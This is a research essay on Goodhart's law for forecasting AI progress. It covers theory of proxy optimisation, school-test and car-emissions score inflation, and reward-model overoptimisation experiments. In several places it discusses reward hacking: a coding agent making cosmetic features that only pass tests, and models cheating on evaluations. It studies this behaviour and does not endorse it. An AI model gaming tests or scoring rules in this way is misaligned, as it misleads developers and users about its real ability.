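Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution, so even strong selection finds few of them. An exploit in a scoring rule can be both much larger and much less rare. Keep the target and noise as before, each with a variance of 1, but suppose that one model in a hundred has an exploit worth 10 points:

| Score | Expected target without exploits | Expected target with exploits |
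|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | −1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 14 | 7 | 2 |

Almost no model that scores 4 has the exploit. About 60% of those that score 6 have it, and these are poor models, since the exploit added 10 points and they still only reached 6. Above 10, the target rises with the score at the old rate again, but it stays 5 points lower than it would have been. A forecaster with data only up to a score of 4 would have had no warning of this.

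The target recovers here because the exploit has a fixed size. If the error is heavy-tailed, there is always some chance of a much larger error. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied proxy optimisation in language models trained against a reward model. Developers usually penalise the trained model for moving far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, hoping to keep its outputs in the range where the reward model is accurate.

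The main theorem assumes that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model and has a finite average. Under these conditions, for any reward level and any KL limit above zero, there is a policy (a rule for choosing outputs) that stays within the limit and has an average proxy reward above that level. If the target is light-tailed, meaning that its extremes are rare enough, a KL divergence near zero also keeps the average target close to its starting value. A KL limit can therefore allow the average proxy reward to rise arbitrarily high while the average target barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

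The proof uses a policy that makes enormous errors slightly more common. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, and a policy produces errors above 10,000 once in a thousand outputs instead of once in a trillion. The average error rises by about 15, or 17 standard deviations of the original error distribution, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02 (in natural-log units). If the policy instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the average error rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If errors are normally distributed, the average error can rise by at most a fifth of a standard deviation at a KL divergence of 0.02.

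Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the target are independent and light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, then gradually removing the penalty lets the average target grow without limit. Under slightly stronger conditions, they get a similar contrast between light and heavy tails when someone keeps every output that scores above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average target of the kept outputs grows without limit if the error is light-tailed, but returns to the average for all outputs if the error is heavy-tailed.

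The theorem only shows that bad policies exist, and training might not find them. When training subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, possibly along with the target. They worry more about a fixed cap on KL divergence, under which they suspect a model would exploit its reward rarely but severely while the quality of its other outputs declined. They base this suspicion on a toy model and don't prove it.

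They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They used one small and one medium-sized open reward model to score tens of thousands of sequences, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked normally distributed, but the medium-sized model's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards from the medium-sized model. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 but would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the two reward models, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

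The scores that forecasters use differ in how large their errors can get. Test accuracy can't go below 0 or above 100%, so its error can't be heavy-tailed. Revenue, speed-ups and time horizons have no such ceiling. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show that counting cheating as success can produce a very large error, but not how often such errors occur. Capping a score would limit the damage but has drawbacks. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

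Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee a good result either. Leo Gao and colleagues found experimentally that optimising hard against small reward models makes the target fall, which wouldn't happen if the error were light-tailed and independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error and the target are not independent, although they allow that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails.

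Dependence between the error and the target can be enough to make stricter selection eventually stop helping. For example, suppose the target is normal with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the mean have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other outputs have no error. The scores are correct on average at every level of quality, and the tails are light. But as the selection threshold rises, nearly all the selected outputs are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and their target value is at most 1.

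### How the target can turn down

Error and target can depend on each other because both draw on the same resources. Suppose a coding agent has six hours. A working feature takes two hours, and a cosmetic feature that only satisfies the tests takes one. The agent can build at most four cosmetic features. The score is the total number of features, and the target is the number that work.

If the agent starts with nothing and adds working and cosmetic features in equal numbers, it runs out of time with two of each. It can still raise the score by dropping one working feature, which frees enough time to make two more cosmetic ones. This leaves it with one working feature and four cosmetic ones. The score rises from 0 to 4 to 5, while the target rises from 0 to 2 and then falls to 1.

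*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this explanation. In reinforcement learning, an agent uses reward to learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The paper describes each policy by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. In a finite environment, all the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the average reward is a linear function on this solid. The angle between the proxy and the true reward shows how similarly they rank policies. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, improving the proxy almost always improves the true reward at first. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

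Making a proxy slightly worse can have a large effect on the target. In the coding example, suppose the score counts a working feature for more than twice as much as a cosmetic one. Trading one working feature for two cosmetic ones then lowers the score, so the agent makes the reverse trade and ends with three working features and no cosmetic ones. If a working feature counts for slightly less than twice as much, the agent ends with one working feature and four cosmetic ones.

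Karwowski and colleagues also measured how often the true reward eventually falls as a proxy is optimised. They generated grid worlds, branching trees and other small environments. The largest random environment had 512 states. In each environment, they made proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in different proportions, then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 results. The effect was milder for short-sighted agents.

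That figure is not a base rate for AI benchmarks, because any fall counted, however small, and the percentage depends on how many of the proxies were close to the true reward. The agents also knew their tiny environments exactly. The experiment does show that a downturn can occur without an adversary or an unusual error distribution, and that it is far from inevitable. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the downturn in their setting.

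### Whether a safe proxy exists

Developers and evaluators might look for a proxy that can be optimised without ever lowering the target. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. If no such policies exist, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, and improving the proxy can never lower the true reward.

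They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or leave it.

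But this safety disappears if the robot may act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, averages 0.1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when every random policy is allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or the two rank all policies identically. This is because average reward is linear in how often the agent does each thing. If two such functions point in different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other.

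For a finite set of policies, some non-trivial unhackable pair always exists. Forecasters compare a finite set of models, so the impossibility result doesn't rule out a benchmark that ranks them correctly. But ranking them correctly is enough to make the benchmark unhackable, and a forecaster also needs the right slope. In another of the cleaning examples, the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts clean rooms. This pair is unhackable. Suppose the robot first cleans only the attic, then the attic and bedroom, then all three rooms. The proxy rises by 1 at each step, but the true reward rises by 1.5 and then 2, so its trend curves upward while the proxy's is straight.

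Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this definition is "clearly too restrictive", because hardly any proxy could satisfy it. They instead define reward hacking as occurring when the trained policy does better than a chosen reference policy on the proxy but worse on the true reward. This is closer to what an evaluator can check, since a developer can compare a new model with the one it replaces. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition is conservative, and leave open when a hackable proxy would be safe under limited optimisation.

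### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

These results leave open how bad the outcome could get. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them. It considers an agent that knows its environment and exactly maximises a fixed proxy.

They compare this agent with two others. One knows nothing and is therefore mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other is extremely capable but pursues a goal unrelated to what people want. It might rearrange the world beyond recognition, so it does much worse than the first. They choose a threshold V between the values these two agents achieve and call anything below it catastrophic. To stay above the threshold, the proxy has to contain a minimum amount of information about the designer's preferences:

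information ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ v)

Here p is the probability that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried, and v is half a standard deviation above the value of pursuing an unrelated goal. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The less attainable each outcome is, the more outcomes the designer has to rank in advance, because the agent may be unable to reach the preferred ones.

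The bound can be small or enormous. With V at 0.5, v at 0.01 and p at one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is tiny by the standards of AI training data. Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger amount for a coding agent, with terabytes needed to specify one outcome, multiplied by millions or billions of outcomes. But D measures how rare safe outcomes are, which is different from the length of an outcome's description. For D to reach terabytes, v would have to be about one divided by 2 to the power of several trillion. They don't measure v or p for a real system, so the theorem doesn't show that the required information is infeasible to obtain.

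They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any information budget, however small, there is some proxy that, when optimised with some limited amount of pressure, does better than the agent that knows nothing. Together the two theorems imply that, when the information requirement exceeds the budget, the target rises under moderate pressure and falls under extreme pressure. The theorems don't specify the amount of pressure at which the target peaks.

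The assumptions made by Marklund and colleagues do not fully support their claim that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development. Their main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones, whereas trained models do generalise from examples. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes, but they argue that this helps little if the outcomes within each cluster are equally hard to reach. The effect of partial generalisation between clusters remains unresolved.

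The theorem assumes a fixed proxy, but real developers also revise their scoring rules when they discover an exploit. Marklund and colleagues agree that updating the objective should help, and leave its effect to future work. They also leave open what happens when a model is trained for a limited time and then deployed with fixed parameters, as is usual, since such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it.

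In an early version of the other paper, the same three researchers defined catastrophe by what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. They later called this definition "problematic" in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious.

The new definition compares the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent with the value of a simple sequence of events unrelated to human preferences. The severity of a catastrophe is the fraction of the difference between these two values that the agent loses. In the paper's small grid-world example, the two values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has lost half of the value people would otherwise have had.

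They also use this scale to criticise the earlier definitions. Knowing that a proxy is hackable doesn't show whether the trained agent will be useful or harmful. Comparing the agent with one reference policy shows whether it is better or worse, but not whether a decline is slight or disastrous. Forecasters have the same problem with the word "gaming", which covers both a score that is two points too high and one that is no longer related to ability.

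### What theory gives a forecaster

Theory describes several ways the relationship between a score and its target can change as the score is optimised, and in some cases it predicts the direction of the error. If independent noise is the only source of error, the highest scores will be too high on average. Outside the range of old data, scores can be too high or too low. The target can also fall while the score rises, a possibility left out of models that allow only a constant or steadily growing gap between them.

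Scores alone can't show which shape applies. Suppose the scores of a group of models have a variance of 2. The target could account for 1 and noise for 1, or the target for 1.8 and noise for 0.2. A score 4 points above average then implies an expected target of 2 points above average in the first case and 3.6 in the second. Repeating the test would help to estimate random noise, but it wouldn't distinguish ability from an exploit that works every time.

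These theories measure optimisation pressure by a selection threshold, the number of variants, the KL divergence or the weight of a penalty, not in time. To convert any of these measures into dates, a forecaster needs to know how fast developers are increasing the pressure, and developers rarely publish that.

Even accurate data on the target can mislead forecasters if it all comes from a period of low optimisation pressure. In the coding agent example, a forecaster who checked the target at scores of 2 and 4 would find values of 1 and 2. They would naturally predict a value of 2.5 at a score of 5, but the actual value would be 1.

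## Historical records of proxies used as targets

A forecaster can track the gap between a proxy and what it is meant to measure only if somebody kept a second measure of the same thing, preferably one that nobody had much reason to optimise. Such records exist for American school tests and European car emissions. The record for British monetary policy in the 1970s, where Goodhart's law comes from, is messier. Computer chips are a useful contrast because chip makers delivered what they were aiming for, yet forecasters could still go badly wrong.

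### Money in 1970s Britain

In 1971 the Bank of England gave up direct limits on bank lending and began to manage the money supply through interest rates. To do this, it needed to know how much money people would hold at each interest rate. Economists had estimated this from data for the 1950s and 1960s, and found that people held more money as incomes rose and less as interest rates rose. The relationship looked stable, so the Bank could, in principle, choose the money growth it wanted and calculate the interest rate that would produce it.

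The relationship broke down within about two years. Broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits as well as cash, grew much faster than the equations implied. The old estimates came from a time when the big banks had agreed not to compete on deposit rates. Once the banks began to compete, deposit rates rose along with other interest rates, so a rate rise did much less to discourage holding money. At times a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money with another, which added to the money supply without paying for any extra spending.

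At first the government did not try to bring money growth down quickly. According to *Chronology of events*, published by Cambridge University Press, the Chancellor, Anthony Barber, warned in a Budget that cutting it at once to much below 3% a quarter would endanger liquidity and employment. Direct pressure on the figure came at the end of 1973 with a scheme nicknamed the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks then had a reason to keep loans off their books. For instance, a bank could guarantee a company's short-term debt and let another investor hold it, so that the company still got the money but the official total did not include it.

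From December 1976 the government also published a yearly target range for £M3, its main measure of broad money. When the authorities abolished the corset in June 1980, lending came back onto the banks' books and £M3 jumped far above its range. Much of this apparent new money was old lending that statisticians could now count. Inflation fell over the next two years while £M3 kept overshooting. A forecaster who extended the earlier link between broad money and prices would have predicted rising inflation.

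Economists had no clean second measure in this case. They noticed the breaks by comparing money with incomes and prices, but different definitions of money gave different answers, so the gap can't be plotted as a series. The money figure still had some value, since broad money surged in 1972 and 1973 and inflation passed 20% in 1975.

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained why forecasters should expect breaks like these. A model fitted to past economic data mostly records how people chose to behave under the policies of the time. If the policy changes, people have reason to choose differently, and the fitted numbers change as well. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expect, and half a point lower for every point by which inflation exceeds that. People have long expected 2%, and actual inflation has wandered between 1% and 3%. A forecaster fits a line and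 gets:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

The model fits past inflation and unemployment perfectly, so the forecaster tells the government that 6% inflation will bring unemployment down to 3%. The government aims for 6% inflation, but once people come to expect it, unemployment goes back to 5%.

More data from the old period wouldn't have helped the forecaster, since people expected 2% throughout it. The forecaster needed to know how people form expectations. Lucas's argument applies much less to relationships that don't depend on anyone's choices, so it is a weaker objection to a law relating computing power to loss than to the link between test scores and ability. That link depends partly on what developers chose to train on, given how much the score mattered at the time.

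### School tests

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, came close to the experiment a forecaster would want. They studied a large, poor American school district that published its schools' results and had changed its commercial test after 1986. In 1990 they went back and gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The scores are grade equivalents, where 3.7 is average for a third-grader in spring and each 0.1 is a month of schooling:

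| Test and year | Maths, median school | Reading, median school |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, 1986 | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| New test, 1987 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Old test given again, 1990 | 3.83 | 3.4 |

In maths, a forecaster who saw only the new test would have concluded that pupils gained six months between 1987 and 1990. But on the old test, pupils in 1990 did about four months worse than pupils in 1986, when schools were still preparing classes for it. The likeliest reading is that the 1986 scores contained about four months of inflation, which disappeared once schools stopped teaching to that test. A real decline would look the same, but changes in the schools' ethnic make-up can't explain the overall drop, because on average there was almost none. (Part of the fall in 1987 came from the new test's more recent and tougher norms.)

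Reading scores, by contrast, fell by eight months when the test changed and regained only one of those months in three years, so scores don't always recover on a new test.

Lack of effort on a test that didn't count probably doesn't explain the gap, and neither does memorising particular questions. Koretz and colleagues also gave some of the pupils a new version of the district's current test, with different questions and no consequences, and scores came within a month of the official ones. What pupils had learned carried over to new questions of the same kind but much less to another publisher's test of the same subject.

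The gap also varied widely between schools. With both tests on comparable norms, the median school did about six months better in maths on the district's test than on the old one. Five of the 36 schools did at least a year better, and one did more than three years better. Subtracting six months from every school's score would have left those schools' scores far too high.

Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores in Texas rose more on the state's own test, the TAAS, than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils. The TAAS decided whether pupils could graduate and affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay, while the NAEP carried no rewards or penalties. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compares the two by dividing each gain by the standard deviation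 of the scores. White pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on the TAAS and 0.13 on the NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on the TAAS, up to 0.49, but pupils of colour gained only 0.15 on the NAEP.

The two tests even showed the gap between black and white pupils moving in opposite directions. On the national test, NAEP, the gap was large and widened slightly. On the state test, TAAS, it started smaller and shrank substantially, to about half the NAEP gap. A forecaster extending the TAAS trend would have predicted that Texas would soon close a gap that was widening on NAEP. Some of the narrowing on TAAS may have come from saturation among the highest-scoring pupils. But saturation also holds down overall gains on TAAS, so without it the two tests would have differed even more in the overall gains they showed.

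Klein and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but they thought it plausible that schools were spending a lot of class time on narrow test preparation, since Texas released its questions after each test and the next year's questions looked much the same. Some of the gains were real. Texas fourth-graders improved on the national maths test by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations between 1992 and 1996, much more than the country as a whole, although scores on the state's own test rose even more over a similar period.

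Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Pupils' scores on the state maths test had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on another maths test. School averages usually correlate more strongly than individual scores, because errors cancel out, but here their correlation was only 0.02. This is roughly what we would expect if pupils within a school differ mainly in ability while schools differ a lot in how hard they drill for the state test. AI scores could similarly be reliable for ranking one developer's models but unreliable for ranking developers. However, the 20 schools weren't a representative sample, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

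Scores rose faster on the state test than on NAEP even in Kentucky, where the test, KIRIS, made little use of multiple choice and mostly asked pupils to write their own answers. FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, from a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, rated the state's programme among the best in the country. Yet Daniel Koretz told Education Week (2008) that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS from 1992 to 1994 while falling slightly on NAEP. *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance* (Lee, McIntire and Coladarci, 2004), a study of state school systems, found that maths gains from 1992 to 1996 were also considerably greater on the state tests of both Kentucky and Maine than on NAEP, although changes in test format make the state series hard to link from year to year.

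Koretz and Sheila Barron examined the question at length in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), and Koretz later counted Kentucky among the most serious examples of score inflation in the research literature. Kentucky teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. In another Education Week piece (2008), Koretz argued that scores become inflated even on a test of the right material if schools neglect other material that matters and if teachers can predict what the next test will look like.

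Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objects that pupils can be expected to improve more on a test aligned with their state's curriculum than on a generic one. The objection is fair, and Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, accept much of it. They say that comparing trends on two tests is useful only when the disparity is very large. Kentucky's reading scores seem to meet that condition, since they moved in opposite directions on the two tests. Texas is more debatable, at least for white pupils, whose reading gain on the state test was a little over twice their gain on the national test. *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems, so Texas and Kentucky were not isolated cases.

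Many states excluded more pupils with disabilities or limited English from the national test in 1998, and Wise recounts that states where exclusions grew more also tended to report larger gains. Kentucky's rise in reading scores between 1994 and 1998 was one of the disputed gains. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state test and concluded that the gains were as large as first reported. So anyone who had forecast no improvement in reading because they thought Kentucky's rising state scores were pure inflation would have been wrong by 1998.

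### Car emissions in the laboratory and on the road

European regulators measure a new car's carbon dioxide emissions in a laboratory. In 2009 the EU set binding limits on the average emissions of each manufacturer's fleet, with fines for exceeding them, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to lower the laboratory figure. They could do that by building more efficient cars or by exploiting leeway in the test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has for many years compared the official figures with fuel use on the road. Some of its data come from a German website where drivers log their fuel. Its 2018 update covered about 1.3 million cars in eight countries.

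According to ICCT's *From laboratory to road*, official emissions from new cars fell by 30% between 2001 and 2017, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Over the same period, the gap between official and actual fuel use more than quadrupled, to 39%. Wheels Within Wales' *mileage gap widens between test and true figures*, reporting on the previous year's edition, puts the 2001 gap at 9%. On those figures, emissions on the road fell by only 11%, from about 185 to 165 grams per kilometre.

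Things got worse as the limits began to bite. The same Welsh report says that from 2012 official emissions fell by nearly 11% but road emissions by just 2%. Combined with the longer series, this implies that official emissions had fallen by about 21% before 2012 and road emissions by about 9%. So the share of the official improvement that reached the road dropped from roughly two-fifths to under one-fifth. (This is rough arithmetic, since it mixes two editions of the data.)

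A forecaster in 2017 who extended the official trend for ten years would have predicted 95 grams in 2027. Adding the 39% gap would have raised that forecast to 132 grams. If road emissions kept falling at their average rate since 2001, they would be at about 154 grams in 2027. Adding the gap corrects the starting point but leaves the error in the slope unchanged.

In 2017 the gap between cars' official and real-world CO2 emissions stopped growing for the first time in years. One flat year isn't enough to show whether manufacturers had run out of ways to exploit the test, and the EU was already replacing it. The new procedure, the WLTP, is meant to represent real driving better, and at first it did, with a gap of only 8% for new combustion-engine cars in 2018. But ICCT's *The gap between real-world and official values for CO2 emissions* found that the gap had grown to 14% by 2022. Over those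 four years, official emissions fell by 7.3%, while real-world emissions fell by 2.3% (Clean Energy Wire, 2024).

The gap grew by about 1.9 percentage points a year under the old test and about 1.5 under the new one. The new test removed most of the gap that had built up, but manufacturers still had the same reason to lower the official number. The two series don't cover exactly the same cars, so the similar growth rates may be partly coincidence.

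EVMagz, a trade publication, reports more recent ICCT figures for 2023, with a gap of about 20% for petrol and diesel cars and about 400% for plug-in hybrids, which can run on either fuel or a charged battery. The official figure for a plug-in hybrid depends on how much of its driving the regulator assumes is electric, and owners use the engine far more than the regulator assumes. The average gap can therefore grow as plug-in hybrids become more common, even if the gap for each type of car stays the same. Suppose ordinary cars have official emissions of 130 grams and a gap of 20%, and plug-in hybrids have official emissions of 30 grams and a gap of 400%. Replacing a tenth of a fleet of ordinary cars with plug-in hybrids would raise the fleet's gap from 20% to about 30%.

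According to the European Environment Agency, new cars have needed devices that record their fuel and electricity use on the road since 2021. EU law requires the Commission to check those records against the official values. Regulators therefore no longer depend on data from volunteers, who may not be typical drivers.

### Chips that kept shrinking and stopped speeding up

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had been doubling every year. He projected that this would continue for a decade, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. By the 1990s the industry was planning around this trend. Chip makers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps listing what each new generation of chips would need, and companies expected to lose customers if they fell behind.

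Chipmakers that targeted transistor density were optimising a proxy, since buyers want fast, cheap computing, not transistors as such. But density is hard to fake, because a rival can open up a chip and count the transistors. Marketing names were easier to manipulate, and labels such as "7 nanometres" eventually stopped matching any particular dimension of the transistor. Density kept rising, and the shared target probably made the trend more reliable, because each supplier could invest expecting the others to be ready on time.

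What failed was the link between density and clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had worked out why shrinking transistors made chips faster without making them hotter. The power that a switching transistor uses is roughly:

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

When every dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4, its capacitance falls by the same factor, its voltage can too, and it can switch 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor therefore halves. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off the same heat as before and runs 40% faster.

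By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when switched off. If the voltage stays fixed in the calculation above, doubling the density at the higher speed doubles the heat. To keep the heat constant with every transistor switching, the chip would have to run about 30% slower.

Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 with about 125 million transistors. By 2020, Apple's M1 had 16 billion transistors on a chip of about the same area, so the count had doubled seven times. A forecaster who added 40% to the clock speed for each doubling would have expected about 40 gigahertz. The M1 ran at 3.2 gigahertz, and the fastest desktop processors that year barely passed 5.

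The stall in clock speeds was visible without an audit, because manufacturers print the speeds on the box and the heat was obvious. The cause was physical rather than gaming, and it would have appeared at that density even if nobody had treated Moore's law as a target. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, it is an extremal failure. Designers responded by putting several processors on one chip, so total computing power kept growing for programs that could divide up their work. AI forecasts depend on a similar chain, from computing power to loss to test scores to useful work. Computing power could stay on trend for years after one of the later links had changed.

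### How the gaps moved

For schools and cars, one can estimate how much of the official improvement also appeared on the second measure:

| Series | Official improvement | On the second measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas reading, white fourth-graders, 1994–98 | 0.31 standard deviations | 0.13 | 42% |
| Car emissions, before 2012 | about 21% | about 9% | 43% |
| Car emissions, after 2012 | nearly 11% | 2% | 18% |
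| Car emissions, new test, 2018–22 | 7.3% | 2.3% | 32% |
| Kentucky reading, 1992–94 | rose sharply | fell slightly | none |

The table is better evidence that the share can change than of what it will be for AI benchmarks. The share for cars more than halved in about a decade, with the same manufacturers and the same test. American pupils also have little in common with language models, so a typical share from the table, such as a third, may not apply to AI benchmarks.

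Of these cases, the gap in car emissions grew most steadily, though its pace varied. In Britain the changes came abruptly when the authorities altered the rules in 1971 and 1980. A forecaster could have known the dates in advance, but probably not the size of the changes. The chip makers' break was also fairly sudden, but nobody had announced it.

Redesigning the measure helped for a while. The new car test cut the gap from 39% to 8%, and the school district's new maths test brought scores down by half a year, though not all of that drop reflected earlier inflation. In both cases the official numbers then improved much faster than the second measure did. A trend line that starts at the date of a new test will therefore probably be too steep at first, because part of the early improvement comes from people learning the test. Reading scores in the same district are a counterexample, since they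 barely rose on the new test.

### Why these cases give no base rate

People remember proxies that failed, but they rarely write papers about targets that kept measuring roughly what they were supposed to for twenty years. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 targets fail badly, and that people write up half of the failures but only 1% of the successes. The literature will then contain 50 failures and 9 successes. A reader who took it as representative would conclude that about 85% of targets fail badly, when the true figure is 10%.

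The Texas study shows how this selection happens. Klein and colleagues examined the state's scores because they had already seen an odd pattern in a small sample of schools. Finding a gap also requires a second measure, which people seldom pay for unless they already doubt the first. The numbers within each case are more trustworthy, because ICCT's data cover cars from many manufacturers, including any that didn't exploit the test, and NAEP sampled pupils from across Texas. These records are therefore decent evidence of how large a gap became in one place and what caused it, but very poor evidence of how often such gaps appear.

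Selection may also have made the published record understate score inflation. Koretz and colleagues needed districts' permission to test for inflation, and many refused because of the burden and the political risk. One of the main sites withdrew weeks before testing, despite a promise of anonymity. If the districts with the most inflated scores were the most likely to refuse, the published gaps are smaller than the gaps in the districts that refused.

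## Experiments on optimising against a reward model

Researchers who train language models can check a proxy against its target themselves by building both, applying as much optimisation pressure as their resources allow, and measuring how each changes.

### A reward model in place of people

Developers often train chatbots to score highly with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. To find out when this training stops helping, researchers would have to keep asking people to judge new answers as optimisation pressure rises, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold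 reward as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels.

They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways: by best-of-n selection, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, a little at a time, so that its answers score higher. They measured the pressure by the KL divergence from the starting model, which for best-of-n depends only on n:

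KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, this is 0 for n = 1, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

### The two curves

As the pressure increased, the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas, with different values of a and b for each method:

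best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a mostly controls how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and b controls how strongly it bends down later. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small d, because its slope is infinite at zero. Of the alternatives tried, one extrapolated worse and others needed an extra parameter.

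The best-of-n formula multiplies out to ad − bd². Its slope, a − 2bd, is zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward peaks at a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), which is more sensitive to errors in the constants. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the best-of-n peak from d = 1 to d = 1.25, and the reinforcement learning peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5.

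In an invented best-of-n example with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold reward is 0.8 at d = 1, which corresponds to picking from about six answers. A straight line from the origin through that point predicts a gold reward of 2.53 at d = 3.16, or about 60,000 answers. The true value on the curve is 1.16, so the forecast is more than twice as high as it should be. It also misses the decline in gold reward after a peak of 1.25 at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Data up to n = 1,000 would therefore show the gold reward levelling off but not falling.

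Gao and colleagues tested their own formula in this way. They chose the best-of-n form after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000. They report that the formula predicted the new results accurately, although they show this in a plot and give no error figure. They also fitted the reinforcement learning formula to the early part of each run and extended it, which is a weaker test because they didn't choose that formula in advance. Still, the best-of-n result is good evidence that measurements of the gold reward under moderate pressure can be used to predict much of how it changes as pressure increases.

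Oddly, the proxy reward was harder to predict than the gold reward. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for it, and the ones they tried gave predictions that were too low when extrapolated to high optimisation pressure. Forecasters mostly see proxy scores, and nothing in the experiment suggests they could work out the gold curve from those alone.

The constants changed smoothly enough with the size of the proxy to predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues think b mostly reflects what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal effects, which arise as the answers move away from the kind the proxy was trained on. The variance-ratio formula implies that independent normal noise can't explain the downturn.

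Developers can also replace the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer collects fresh labels and trains a new proxy for each of k equal stretches of d. If a and b stay the same each time, the gold reward becomes:

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The peak is then k times as far out and k times as high. They did not test this, and it can't hold for very large k. But if it is roughly right, a forecaster who uses the curve for one fixed proxy will expect the decline much too early.

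### Comparing amounts of pressure

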